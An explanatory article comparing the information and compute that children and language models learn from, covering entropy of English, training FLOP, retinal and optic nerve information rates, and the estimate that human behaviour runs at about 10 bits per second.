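# How much information and computation humans and AI systems learn from

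## How information and computation are counted

Researchers who compare human and machine learning often start with how much data each learner receives. By one count, a four-year-old has received as much data as the largest language model (a program that learns to predict text), but by another, the child has received about a million times less.

Both counts can be right. The first, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun made popular, adds up signals in the nerve between the eye and the brain, while the second adds up words. Understanding why they differ so much requires a few units, and a page of English can illustrate nearly all of them. Suppose the page has 3,000 characters, including spaces, or about 500 words.

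### Bits, entropy and redundancy

A bit is the information needed to settle one question with two equally likely answers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) explains it with the game Twenty Questions. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty questions can identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. In general, picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, called its surprisal. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 carries 10 bits.

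Computers normally store each character of plain English text as 8 bits, or one byte, so the page takes up 24,000 bits (3,000 bytes). This is its storage size, the space a file or stream occupies as recorded. The page could fit into far fewer bits because English is predictable. A reader who has seen "the cat sat on the m" can probably guess the next two letters. Entropy is the average number of bits per symbol still needed after a predictor has used everything predictable about the source. The usual figure for English is about 1 bit per character, so an ideal compression program could fit the page into roughly 3,000 bits. The rest is redundancy, the part of a signal that one could predict from the other parts.

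The 1-bit figure goes back to Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.14 bits, accounting for pairs of letters lowers it to 3.56, and accounting for triples lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer sequences, so he relied on people's implicit knowledge of the statistics of their own language. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, guessing at each letter until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times.

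Writing down the number of guesses for each letter turns the passage into a string that consists mostly of 1s. Shannon argued that this string contains the same information as the passage, since an identical twin of the subject, making the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from it. The guess counts therefore put limits on the entropy of English. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy F lies between two sums over i:

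Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

For subjects who knew the preceding 100 letters, the lower and upper limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The evidence was thin because the main experiment used only a hundred samples of fifteen letters each, all from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. The lower limit also strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, although Shannon roughly calculated that human mistakes were too small to invalidate it.

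The estimate has still held up well. Language models now repeat Shannon's experiment on a much larger scale, and they give a probability for every possible continuation instead of a single guess. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on web text and found values within Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context. The values kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters. Poetry was less predictable than web text or Wikipedia, and its values seemed to level off. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token, which is 3.7 bits per token, or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at the paper's ratio of three to four characters per token. All these results are upper limits, since a better predictor might find regularities that today's models miss. One bit per character is therefore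 a good round number for ordinary prose, though probably somewhat high for long documents.

The redundancy of a text depends on the number of bits per letter it is measured against. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 75% redundant relative to random letters, which carry 4.7 bits each. The same text is about 88% redundant relative to the 8 bits a computer uses to store each letter.

An information rate is the number of bits per second that a channel, such as a nerve or a person's behaviour, carries about something after subtracting noise. A typist who copies the page at 120 words a minute strikes ten keys a second. Storing those characters takes 80 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister count the typist's information rate as 10 bits per second, because only about 1 bit per keystroke can't be predicted from the preceding text. They also ignore how hard the typist hits each key, since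 that variation doesn't affect the task and so counts as noise. For a nerve cell, experimenters measure the noise by presenting the same stimulus many times and recording how much the response varies.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, each about three quarters of an English word on average. One collection of web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) occupied 96 gigabytes and contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. At that ratio, the sample page is about 700 tokens. The paper's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so encoding each token without using its predictability takes 15.6 bits, or about 11,000 bits for the page. That is less than half the page's size as characters, but more than three times its entropy.

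A parameter, or weight, is one adjustable number in a neural network. People often compare parameters loosely with synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The lecture notes *Computational Foundations* estimate that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the largest language models have over a trillion parameters, and add that nobody knows how comparable the two are.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how it works. The parameters start at random values. The model reads a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes the surprisal of the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The average surprisal is the loss. A lower loss means that the model could encode the text in fewer bits, so pretraining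 amounts to building a compressor. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because the entropy of the data is unknown. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, lists this among the drawbacks of using loss as a yardstick. Loss also doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that in this stage they learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

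The work of training comes in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication; FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model, and a short rule gives it to a fair approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train the model on one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, it then calculates how the parameter should change and how much of the error to attribute to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition, which adds 4 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters therefore uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train on the sample page once, and would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP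 to train on 15 trillion tokens.

That is near the top of the range for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and co-founded Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

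*Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains how to apply the rule. Text used twice in training counts twice. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, only the active ones count. The rule can also overestimate computation. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind nearly all language models since, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count comes to 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas multiplying the full 213 million parameters by 6 and by the number of tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from parameters that the computer looks up in a table instead of multiplying. Kaplan and colleagues leave these out of their parameter count because the relation between a model's size and its loss is cleaner without them. Errors of this size matter little here, since Epoch AI's own margins run from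 a factor of 3 for its most confident estimates to a factor of 31 for its speculative ones.

Data and compute can substitute for each other. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient, reaching the same loss after fewer tokens but using more compute per token.

### Where to take the measurement

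Information reaches both people and models in stages, and a researcher can count it at any stage. The table pairs each human stage with the closest stage in a model, though some pairs match only roughly.

| In a person | In a model | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the eye | Raw files, before any selection | The supply, most of which goes no further |
| Signals in the receptors | Raw files, in bytes | A full recording, redundancy included |
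| Signals in the optic nerve | Tokens, in bytes | The form in which input reaches the learner |
| Words heard | Tokens, converted to words | The amount of language |
| Information used in behaviour | Entropy of the tokens | Only the unpredictable part |
| Information remembered | Information that the weights retain | What is left after learning |

The rate of information falls sharply between the eye and behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour receptors of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, the optic nerve carries 100 million or less, and behaviour runs at about 10.

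A person reading 250 words a minute finishes the sample page in two minutes. At the data rates above, up to 24 gigabytes pass through the receptors of one eye in that time, and up to 1.5 gigabytes through its optic nerve. A model that trains on the same page receives a 3-kilobyte file. The optic nerve therefore carries up to 500,000 times as much data as the file contains. Because the person and the model read the same 500 words, this ratio comes entirely from measuring the person's input at the nerve and the model's at the file.

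The extra gigabytes include the grain of the paper, the reader's own hands and movement at the edge of the room. None of this is in the text file, and a child does learn from some of it. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know how much language a learner needs should count words on both sides. If the question is how much a learner could in principle find out about the physical world, there is reason to measure the input at the nerve, and the comparison should then be with a model that takes in video. Even among AI systems, the counts can't be converted into one another. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts words for language models, images for vision models and time steps for game-playing programs, and warns that direct comparison works only within one domain.

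### Amount of data and usefulness for learning

Even two counts from the same point can mislead, because neither storage size nor entropy measures how much there is to learn. On a screen of white noise, every pixel takes a random value independent of its neighbours. No program can compress the image, so its entropy is as high as the format allows. Yet someone who has watched the screen for a year can predict the next pixel no better than on the first day. A page of 3,000 random letters and spaces has an entropy of about 14,000 bits, nearly five times that of the English page, but a reader learns nothing from it. A page that repeats one letter 3,000 times has almost no entropy, and a reader learns almost nothing from it either.

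Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate the two ingredients. Take every program P that can predict the data X within a fixed budget of computation, and find the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The first term, the length of the program, measures the structure that a learner can extract and is called epiplexity. The second term measures the remaining randomness, as the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For white noise, the best program is a single line that treats all values as equally likely, so the epiplexity is close to zero. Photographs of animals have high epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels lowers it.

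Nobody can search through every program, so in practice researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and tracking the loss. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 starts at roughly 15.6 bits per token, and training on English lowers that to a few bits. The area between the falling loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much structure has moved from the data into the weights. For a typical dataset, this estimate is orders of magnitude smaller than the random content. A learner finds regularities in the redundancy that a compression program removes. Epiplexity does not measure how useful those regularities are, and a dataset can be rich in patterns that are irrelevant to a given task.

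The split between structure and noise also depends on the learner. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long sequence that a learner without the seed cannot distinguish from random noise, even though a few lines of code produce it. With more computation, a learner can find structure in data that looked random before. Computation can even replace data entirely. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which received the rules of its board games but no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

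## How many bits the senses send to the brain

Researchers have measured the eye's output better than any other sense's, and the popular claim that a small child receives as much data as a language model depends on this output. Receptor cells at the back of the eye detect light. Other cells in the retina combine the receptors' signals, and retinal ganglion cells send the result to the brain along their long fibres, which form the optic nerve.

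Estimates for these stages differ partly because some are capacities and others are actual rates. A channel's capacity is the highest information rate it could reach with the best possible input. Zheng and Meister point out that people and nerve cells rarely run at capacity.

### The capacity of the receptors

A human retina has about 6 million cones, the receptors for daylight and colour, and about 100 million rods, the receptors for dim light. Zheng and Meister leave out the rods because cones account for almost all of everyday vision. They calculate the capacity of one cone from the range, noise and bandwidth of its voltage. The voltage can vary over a range of about 100 millivolts. In good light it fluctuates by about 1 millivolt when the same stimulus is repeated, so the cone can signal roughly 100 distinct levels. Its bandwidth is about 20 hertz, which means the voltage can rise and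 fall about 20 times a second.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem turns these numbers into a capacity. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, it reads:

capacity ≈ bandwidth × log₂(signal power ÷ noise power)

Power grows with the square of voltage, so the ratio is 100², or 10,000. Its base-2 logarithm is 13.3, and multiplying by 20 gives about 270 bits per second per cone. Six million cones have a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second.

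An eye would reach this figure only if every cone received bright light that varied over its full range, at full speed, and independently of the light on neighbouring cones. White noise on a screen comes closer to this than ordinary indoor scenes do.

### An upper estimate for the optic nerve

Ganglion cells signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are much alike, so the information is in their timing. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) calculates how much information one spike could carry by dividing time into short slots that either contain a spike or don't. If a cell fires r spikes per second on average, and the timing matters to within Δτ seconds, the maximum is about log₂(e/rΔτ) bits per spike, where e is about 2.718. Rare spikes carry more because each one is more surprising. A cell that fires a few times a second, with timing precise to a few milliseconds, could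 convey up to ten bits per spike.

Noise lowers this considerably. Measurements in many types of neuron range from 1 to 4 bits per spike, and Zheng and Meister use 2. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and particularly strong stimuli can make them fire an average of 50 spikes per second. At 2 bits per spike, the nerve would then carry 100 million bits per second, but an eye seldom receives stimuli that strong.

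### What guinea pig retinas transmit

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured the rate under more ordinary conditions. They used electrodes to record spikes from guinea pig retinas while projecting films onto the tissue. The films imitated the main kinds of motion an animal's eye receives: sudden shifts of gaze, the flow of the scene as the animal moves, moving objects, and the eye's slight jitter when the gaze is fixed. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds and ran 60 to 100 times.

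Repeating the film let Koch and colleagues separate signal from noise. They cut each recording into 5-millisecond slots, marked each slot with a 1 if the cell fired and a 0 if it didn't, and looked at patterns of up to eight slots. They calculated the total entropy from the variety of patterns over the whole film, and the noise entropy from the variety across repeats at the same moment of the film. The information rate is the total entropy minus the noise entropy.

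They also calculated each cell's capacity, the rate it would reach if its spikes were perfectly repeatable and independent of one another. With R spikes per second and slots of Δt seconds, the chance of a spike in any slot is p = RΔt, and the capacity is

C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / Δt

On average, total entropy filled 91% of a cell's capacity and noise entropy filled 65%, which leaves 26% for information. A cell with a capacity of 40 bits per second would produce about 36 bits of entropy per second, made up of 26 bits of noise and 10 bits of information about the picture.

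The seven types of ganglion cell in the study averaged 6 to 13 bits per second per cell. The rate varied with the type of cell but hardly at all with the film being shown. "Brisk-transient" cells, which respond to a change with a short, intense burst, had the highest rate, at 13 bits per second. They account for only about 6,000 of the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 optic nerve fibres, so together they send 78,000 bits per second, or 9% of the total. "Local-edge" cells are slower, but there are about 20,000 of them, and together they send nearly twice as much as the brisk-transient cells.

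The rates for all the cell types add up to about 875,000 bits per second for one guinea pig eye. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so at the same rate per fibre it would carry about 8.75 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues compare the human rate only loosely to an Ethernet connection, but it is reasonable to round it to 10 million bits per second.

This is a tenth of the upper estimate, mainly because the cells fired less often. Most types averaged between 3 and 8 spikes per second during the films. Faster firing would also raise the total less than proportionally, because the information per spike fell from about 3.5 bits in the slowest cells to about 1 bit in the fastest. Koch and colleagues calculate that a cell firing 40 times a second would send only 1.1 bits per spike. At 1.1 bits per spike, even a million fibres firing 50 times a second would carry about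 55 million bits per second, roughly half the upper estimate.

The eye saves energy by staying well below its maximum. Spikes are the main use of energy in neural signalling, and cells that fire slowly send more information per spike. Koch and colleagues calculated that sending 300 bits per second takes about 140 spikes per second in total if each fibre fires at 4 spikes per second, but about 270 if each fires at 40.

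### Whether the fibres are independent

The total of 875,000 comes from treating every fibre as a separate channel, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite right. Ganglion cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so some of the information one cell sends duplicates what its neighbours send, and the total counts it more than once.

In an extreme case, the duplication is very large. Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2014), in *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population*, showed a single dark bar moving at random to retinas from salamanders and guinea pigs. They could reconstruct the bar's position to within about 0.15 degrees of visual angle from the spikes of 140 guinea pig cells. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few cells and only slowly after about 70, because each additional cell mostly repeated information from the others. Even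 cells far from the bar carried information about it. A hundred cells responding to a single changing number, the bar's position, are bound to overlap, whereas a natural scene gives them much more information to carry.

Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, ran a more realistic test on a primate, the marmoset. They moved photographs across the retina along paths recorded from the eyes of marmosets looking at natural scenes. They then compared the information that a pair of cells carries together, I₁₂, with what each carries alone:

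redundancy = (I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂) ÷ the smaller of I₁ and I₂

A redundancy of 0 means that the two cells are independent, and a redundancy of 1 means that one of them adds no information. Redundancy between neighbouring parasol cells could exceed 0.2. If each cell carried 10 bits per second, a redundancy of 0.2 would mean that the pair carried 18 bits per second instead of 20. Midget cells that respond to darkening showed much less redundancy, and often none.

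A correction this small would hardly change the total, but it applies only to pairs of cells. Each ganglion cell has several neighbours of its own type and shares its patch of the scene with cells of other types, so the loss over a whole nerve could be much larger. Correlated cells can also sometimes convey more together than they do separately, which would raise the total, but Karamanlis and colleagues found the correlations that could produce this effect to be small. The independence assumption therefore probably makes the total too high, though we can't tell by how much from measurements on pairs.

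### Other animals, other stimuli and short films

Nearly a third of the guinea pig total is based on only 18 cells. Koch and colleagues could not assign about 30% of the fibres to any of the types they had studied, so they gave these fibres the average rate of 18 cells they had recorded but not classified, 9 bits per second. The other rates come from better samples, but all of them depend on the stimulus. *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2004), published two years earlier, reported higher averages for the guinea pig retina, 21 bits per second for brisk cells and 13 for sluggish ones. The later study attributes at least part of the difference between the two papers' rates to the earlier use of white noise, which is less predictable than a natural scene. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review by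 Kim, Roh and Im (2022), reports only 1.8 to 3 bits per second for rabbit cells responding to flashed spots.

Isolated retina might also behave differently from an eye in a living animal. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* tested this in mice. Cells in awake mice fired much more, averaging 34 spikes per second, but a typical cell sent 7.5 bits per second, compared with 6.2 in isolated retina. The information per spike fell from 2.3 bits to 0.3. This supports the measured figure of about 9 bits per fibre and counts against the upper estimate, which combines a high firing rate with 2 bits per spike.

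It is harder to check whether the rodent figures apply to humans, whose eyes contain a different mixture of cells from guinea pigs'. According to *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells*, four types of midget and parasol cell make up 50 to 70% of all ganglion cells in primates, and nearly all of those in the fovea, the small central area that provides the sharpest vision. The difference in mixture would matter little if human cells all fell within the guinea pig range of 6 to 13 bits per second, because the nerve would then carry between 6 and 13 million bits per second whatever the proportions. However, it is uncertain whether human cells fall within that range.

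Newer primate studies have focused on other questions. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, recorded 936 macaque cells of 12 types while flashing 10,000 natural images. They compared the timing of the responses and found that some types produce entirely different firing patterns from others, but they did not calculate information rates. Karamanlis and colleagues report how much the cells overlap, but not a total for the nerve. Kim and colleagues, 16 years after the guinea pig study, still used its figure of 875,000 bits per second to illustrate how much the eye sends to the brain.

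The length of the films matters because, as Kim and colleagues note, subtracting noise entropy from total entropy takes a lot of data. With too few repeats, rare patterns never appear, which makes the estimate of noise entropy too low and the information rate too high. Koch and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the entropies from increasing amounts of data and extrapolating to an unlimited amount. Their 5-millisecond slots could make the rate too low, because they miss any information in finer timing. That loss is probably modest for most cells, since their spikes shifted by an average of 15 to 40 milliseconds from one repeat to the next.

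### How the retina can send so much less than the cones could

The cones' capacity is about 160 times the measured rate of the nerve. Most of that gap need not be lost visual information, because light in natural scenes is highly predictable. A point on a wall usually has nearly the same brightness as the points beside it, and as it had itself a moment earlier. Neighbouring cones therefore produce similar signals, and the cones together convey far less than 1.6 billion bits per second about a real scene.

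The neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested in 1959 that the retina removes this redundancy before it sends anything to the brain. A compression program shrinks a page of English by the same principle. Many ganglion cells respond to the difference between the light in a small patch, the centre, and the light in the area around it, the surround. The two nearly cancel on a blank wall, so the cell signals little, but they differ at the edge of a window, and the cell responds. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* describes a hypothesis that the surround serves as a prediction of the centre, so the cell transmits only the error. Adaptation similarly reduces redundancy over time, because a cell's response to a steady light fades.

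The eye has to limit how much it sends to the brain. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* points out that humans have about a hundred receptors for every optic nerve fibre, and that faster firing requires thicker fibres and more energy.

But the retina is far from an ideal compressor. Karamanlis and colleagues found that when marmosets' gaze jumped to a new part of a picture, the activity of parasol cells that respond to brightening was almost as correlated as the light itself. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* compared four types of primate cell. All four strengthened their surrounds in response to natural stimuli, as Barlow's idea predicts, but in three of them this did little to reduce redundancy. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that bursts shared by many cells may help the brain detect important features such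 as edges, in which case some of the redundancy would be useful.

The retina also discards detail that the brain could not have predicted. Zheng and Meister note that sharpness and colour resolution fall steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, largely because of the retina's circuits. People seldom notice, because they can look directly at anything that interests them.

### Two eyes

All these figures are for one eye. Two eyes have twice the capacity, or 3.2 billion bits per second at the cones and up to 200 million in the two nerves. The information grows by less, because both eyes look at much the same scene, though slight differences between the two views indicate depth. The brain combines the views only after the signals have travelled along both nerves, in the primary visual cortex according to Zheng and Meister. Together the nerves must carry at least as much information as one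 of them and at most the sum of the two, so the second eye multiplies the total by between 1 and 2, which is a small factor compared with the other uncertainties.

### Hearing, touch and the other senses

A total for any other sense needs a count of nerve fibres and an information rate for each fibre, and the rate is the less certain of the two. *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters* reports that early estimates for nerve cells in general ranged from 0.3 to 4,000 bits per second, partly because researchers made different assumptions about how spikes encode information. If only the number of spikes matters, a fibre carries much less information than if the brain also uses their exact timing.

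A human auditory nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres. The early estimates would put its rate anywhere between 9,000 and 120 million bits per second, and recordings from frogs narrow this range a little. Koch and colleagues cite work in which fibres of the frog's auditory nerve, responding to lifelike sounds, sometimes used about 90% of their capacity, three times the share that optic fibres use. They suggest that hearing can do this by amplifying the particular sounds an animal expects, whereas the eye sees scenes too varied for such tuning. If each human auditory fibre carried three times as much information as an average guinea pig optic fibre, one ear would send about 800,000 bits per second. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it relies on data from frogs and guinea pigs and because auditory fibres can fire faster than it assumes.

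Estimates for touch, body position, smell and taste are even less certain. None of these senses has an established total that, like the eye's, adds up recordings of identified cell types under natural conditions. Touch and body position are especially hard to total because their receptors are spread unevenly through the skin, muscles and joints, so a recording from a fingertip is a poor guide to the back. A sense with 100,000 fibres would send about 900,000 bits per second at the eye's average rate per fibre, a tenth of what one eye sends. At the rates per fibre in the early estimates, it could send anywhere from 30,000 to 400 million bits per second. Vision probably supplies most of the brain's input because the optic nerves have so many fibres, but this assumes that fibres in the other senses don't each carry vastly more.

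### Totals over a childhood

A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours (58 million seconds) by around age four, and about 200 million seconds by around age twelve. Multiplying these times by the three rates for one eye gives the totals in the table. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits.

| Where the count is taken | Bits per second, one eye | To about age four | To about age twelve |
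|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, at capacity | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes | 40,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, upper estimate | 100 million | 720 terabytes | 2,500 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, scaled from guinea pigs | 10 million | 72 terabytes | 250 terabytes |

The total depends much more on the choice of row than on the child's age. Going from age four to twelve multiplies it by about 3.5, while using the cones instead of the measured nerve multiplies it by 160. The first two rows are upper limits that no child's eye sustains for hours. The last row is the most realistic, though overlap between fibres probably makes it too high as well.

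Multiplying a rate by years of waking time also assumes that every hour brings as much new information as the first. The guinea pig films lasted less than half a minute, so the rate excludes only what was predictable within a few dozen milliseconds, not what was predictable from the day before. If a child wakes in the same bedroom a thousand times, the table includes the signals from its walls in full each time. A file of everything that passed along the nerve would be that large, but a good compression program with a long memory could make it much smaller.

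## How much of the input people use and remember

People act on only a tiny part of what their eyes send to the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and they calculate from this that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a cheap memory stick. If they are right, the terabytes that pass along a child's optic nerves are a poor measure of how much the child learns.

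### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister start from the range of things a person might do in the next second, and subtract the variation that makes no difference to the task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the possible actions. H(A|C) is the entropy left over for someone who knows the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero. The calculation needs a definite task, because otherwise the answer depends on how finely an observer measures. For example, a scratched toe has many more possible positions when measured in microns than in centimetres.

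For a copy typist, the actions that matter are keystrokes. Ten keystrokes a second at about 1 bit each give a rate of 10 bits per second. Typists seem to depend on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when typing random characters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is roughly 2¹⁰ and so corresponds to 10 bits.

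To check whether slow fingers limit the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, which separates taking information in from acting on it. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and solved it in the remaining 7 seconds or so. If hands were the bottleneck, studying should have taken much less time than solving.

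The cuber has to hold the arrangement in memory for only a few seconds, but longer delays give similar rates. In one memory sport, contestants study a shuffled deck of cards and recall the order five minutes later. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so a champion who studied a deck for 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second. In another, contestants memorise random binary digits for five minutes. The record is 1,467 digits, or 5 bits per second.

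The activities in Zheng and Meister's survey have rates of about 5 to 50 bits per second. The rate is 5 for pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up, 7 for expert Tetris, and 13 for following a spoken presentation. Reading is among the fastest, at 28 to 45. That range assumes the eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters there, at 1 bit per letter. A person who reads the sample page in two minutes reads 25 characters a second, which at 1 bit per character is slightly below the range.

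Some of the other high figures are less reliable. The survey gives 39 bits per second for speech, but Zheng and Meister note that this includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites the same 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and only about 13 for the words. The top figure, 30 to 50 bits per second, comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. Picking two objects from a repertoire of a thousand takes 20 bits, so the rate is 40 bits per second, but people only had to sustain it for half a second.

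Zheng and Meister consider many of their numbers reliable only to within a factor of two. Older estimates are close to theirs. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a table from the 1980s that lists conscious processing at 40 bits per second at most.

### The factor of 100 million

The cones of one eye have a capacity of over a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister divide a billion by the 10 bits per second of human behavior to get a ratio of 100 million, which they call the sifting number. The ratio falls to a million if the input is measured at the optic nerve, which carries an estimated 10 million bits per second, a figure scaled up from guinea pigs.

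The brain also makes some use of the other bits. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It extracts 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits, but it has to process a great many pixels to get those 10 bits right. A driver's choice to brake for a child on the road is likewise worth very few bits, but recognising the child takes far more visual information. The 10 bits per second measure the resulting choices, and a learner might also retain some of the information used to make them.

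### Posture and movement

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the survey leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who praised the work in Scientific American, also described the speed limit as a limit on conscious thought.

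Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition, but the unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar accept this and apply the figure of 10 bits per second only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

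Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reconciles the two positions by arguing that the measure counts choices, not the movements that carry them out. A person solving a Rubik's Cube who decides to turn one face makes one choice among a few. Positioning the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch all serve that choice, so they add nothing to the count. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, practised routines and the mechanics of the cube handle these details.

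*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle published by the brain-implant company Paradromics, roughly estimates the information in movement. It assumes that a body has 14 groups of joints, each taking one of 10 positions 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This overestimates the rate by treating joints as independent and underestimates it by allowing only 10 positions for each group. Even so, it suggests that movement could carry dozens of times more information than deliberate choice.

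This omission matters when comparing learners because people learn much of how they move. Jiang describes how someone learning to ride a bicycle repeatedly makes an error, senses it and corrects it. Each correction can teach the rider something, but the survey counts almost none of them.

### A lifetime of learning in 4 gigabytes

Zheng and Meister use their rate of 10 bits per second to calculate an upper limit on how much a person can learn. Someone who took in information at that rate for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Adding a generous allowance for the genome's contribution gives a total of about 5 gigabytes.

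Zheng and Meister compare this with the brain's storage capacity. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and recording the strength of each takes about 5 bits, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which they round to 50 terabytes. This is an upper limit too, since most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. The capacity is still about 10,000 times what is needed, and they conclude that the brain has room to store things very inefficiently.

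At 10 bits per waking second, a child would have taken in about 73 megabytes by age four and 250 megabytes by age twelve. One optic nerve, at the rate estimated from guinea pigs, would have delivered a million times as much.

Choosing another rate from the survey changes little. A century at 45 bits per second, the fastest reading rate, comes to 18 gigabytes, and a century at Angle's 465 would be about 180 gigabytes, still less than 1% of the space in the synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, accepts the comparison and infers that the brain must interleave its memories on a huge scale. Cook also doubts that synapses are the only place the brain stores memories. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replace most of their spines (the tiny outgrowths that receive synapses) every two weeks, yet memories can last for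 decades. If cells also keep memories in some other form, 50 terabytes isn't the upper limit on what the brain can store.

The larger uncertainty is whether 10 bits per second is a limit on learning. It is a limit only if everything stored in long-term memory first passes through the kind of perception that memory champions use.

### What the kittens learned

Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain might unconsciously absorb far more from the images that cross the retina all day. They use an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical black and white stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, the edges they saw lay within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Zheng and Meister argue that even if the match had been perfect, the kittens would have learned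 only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

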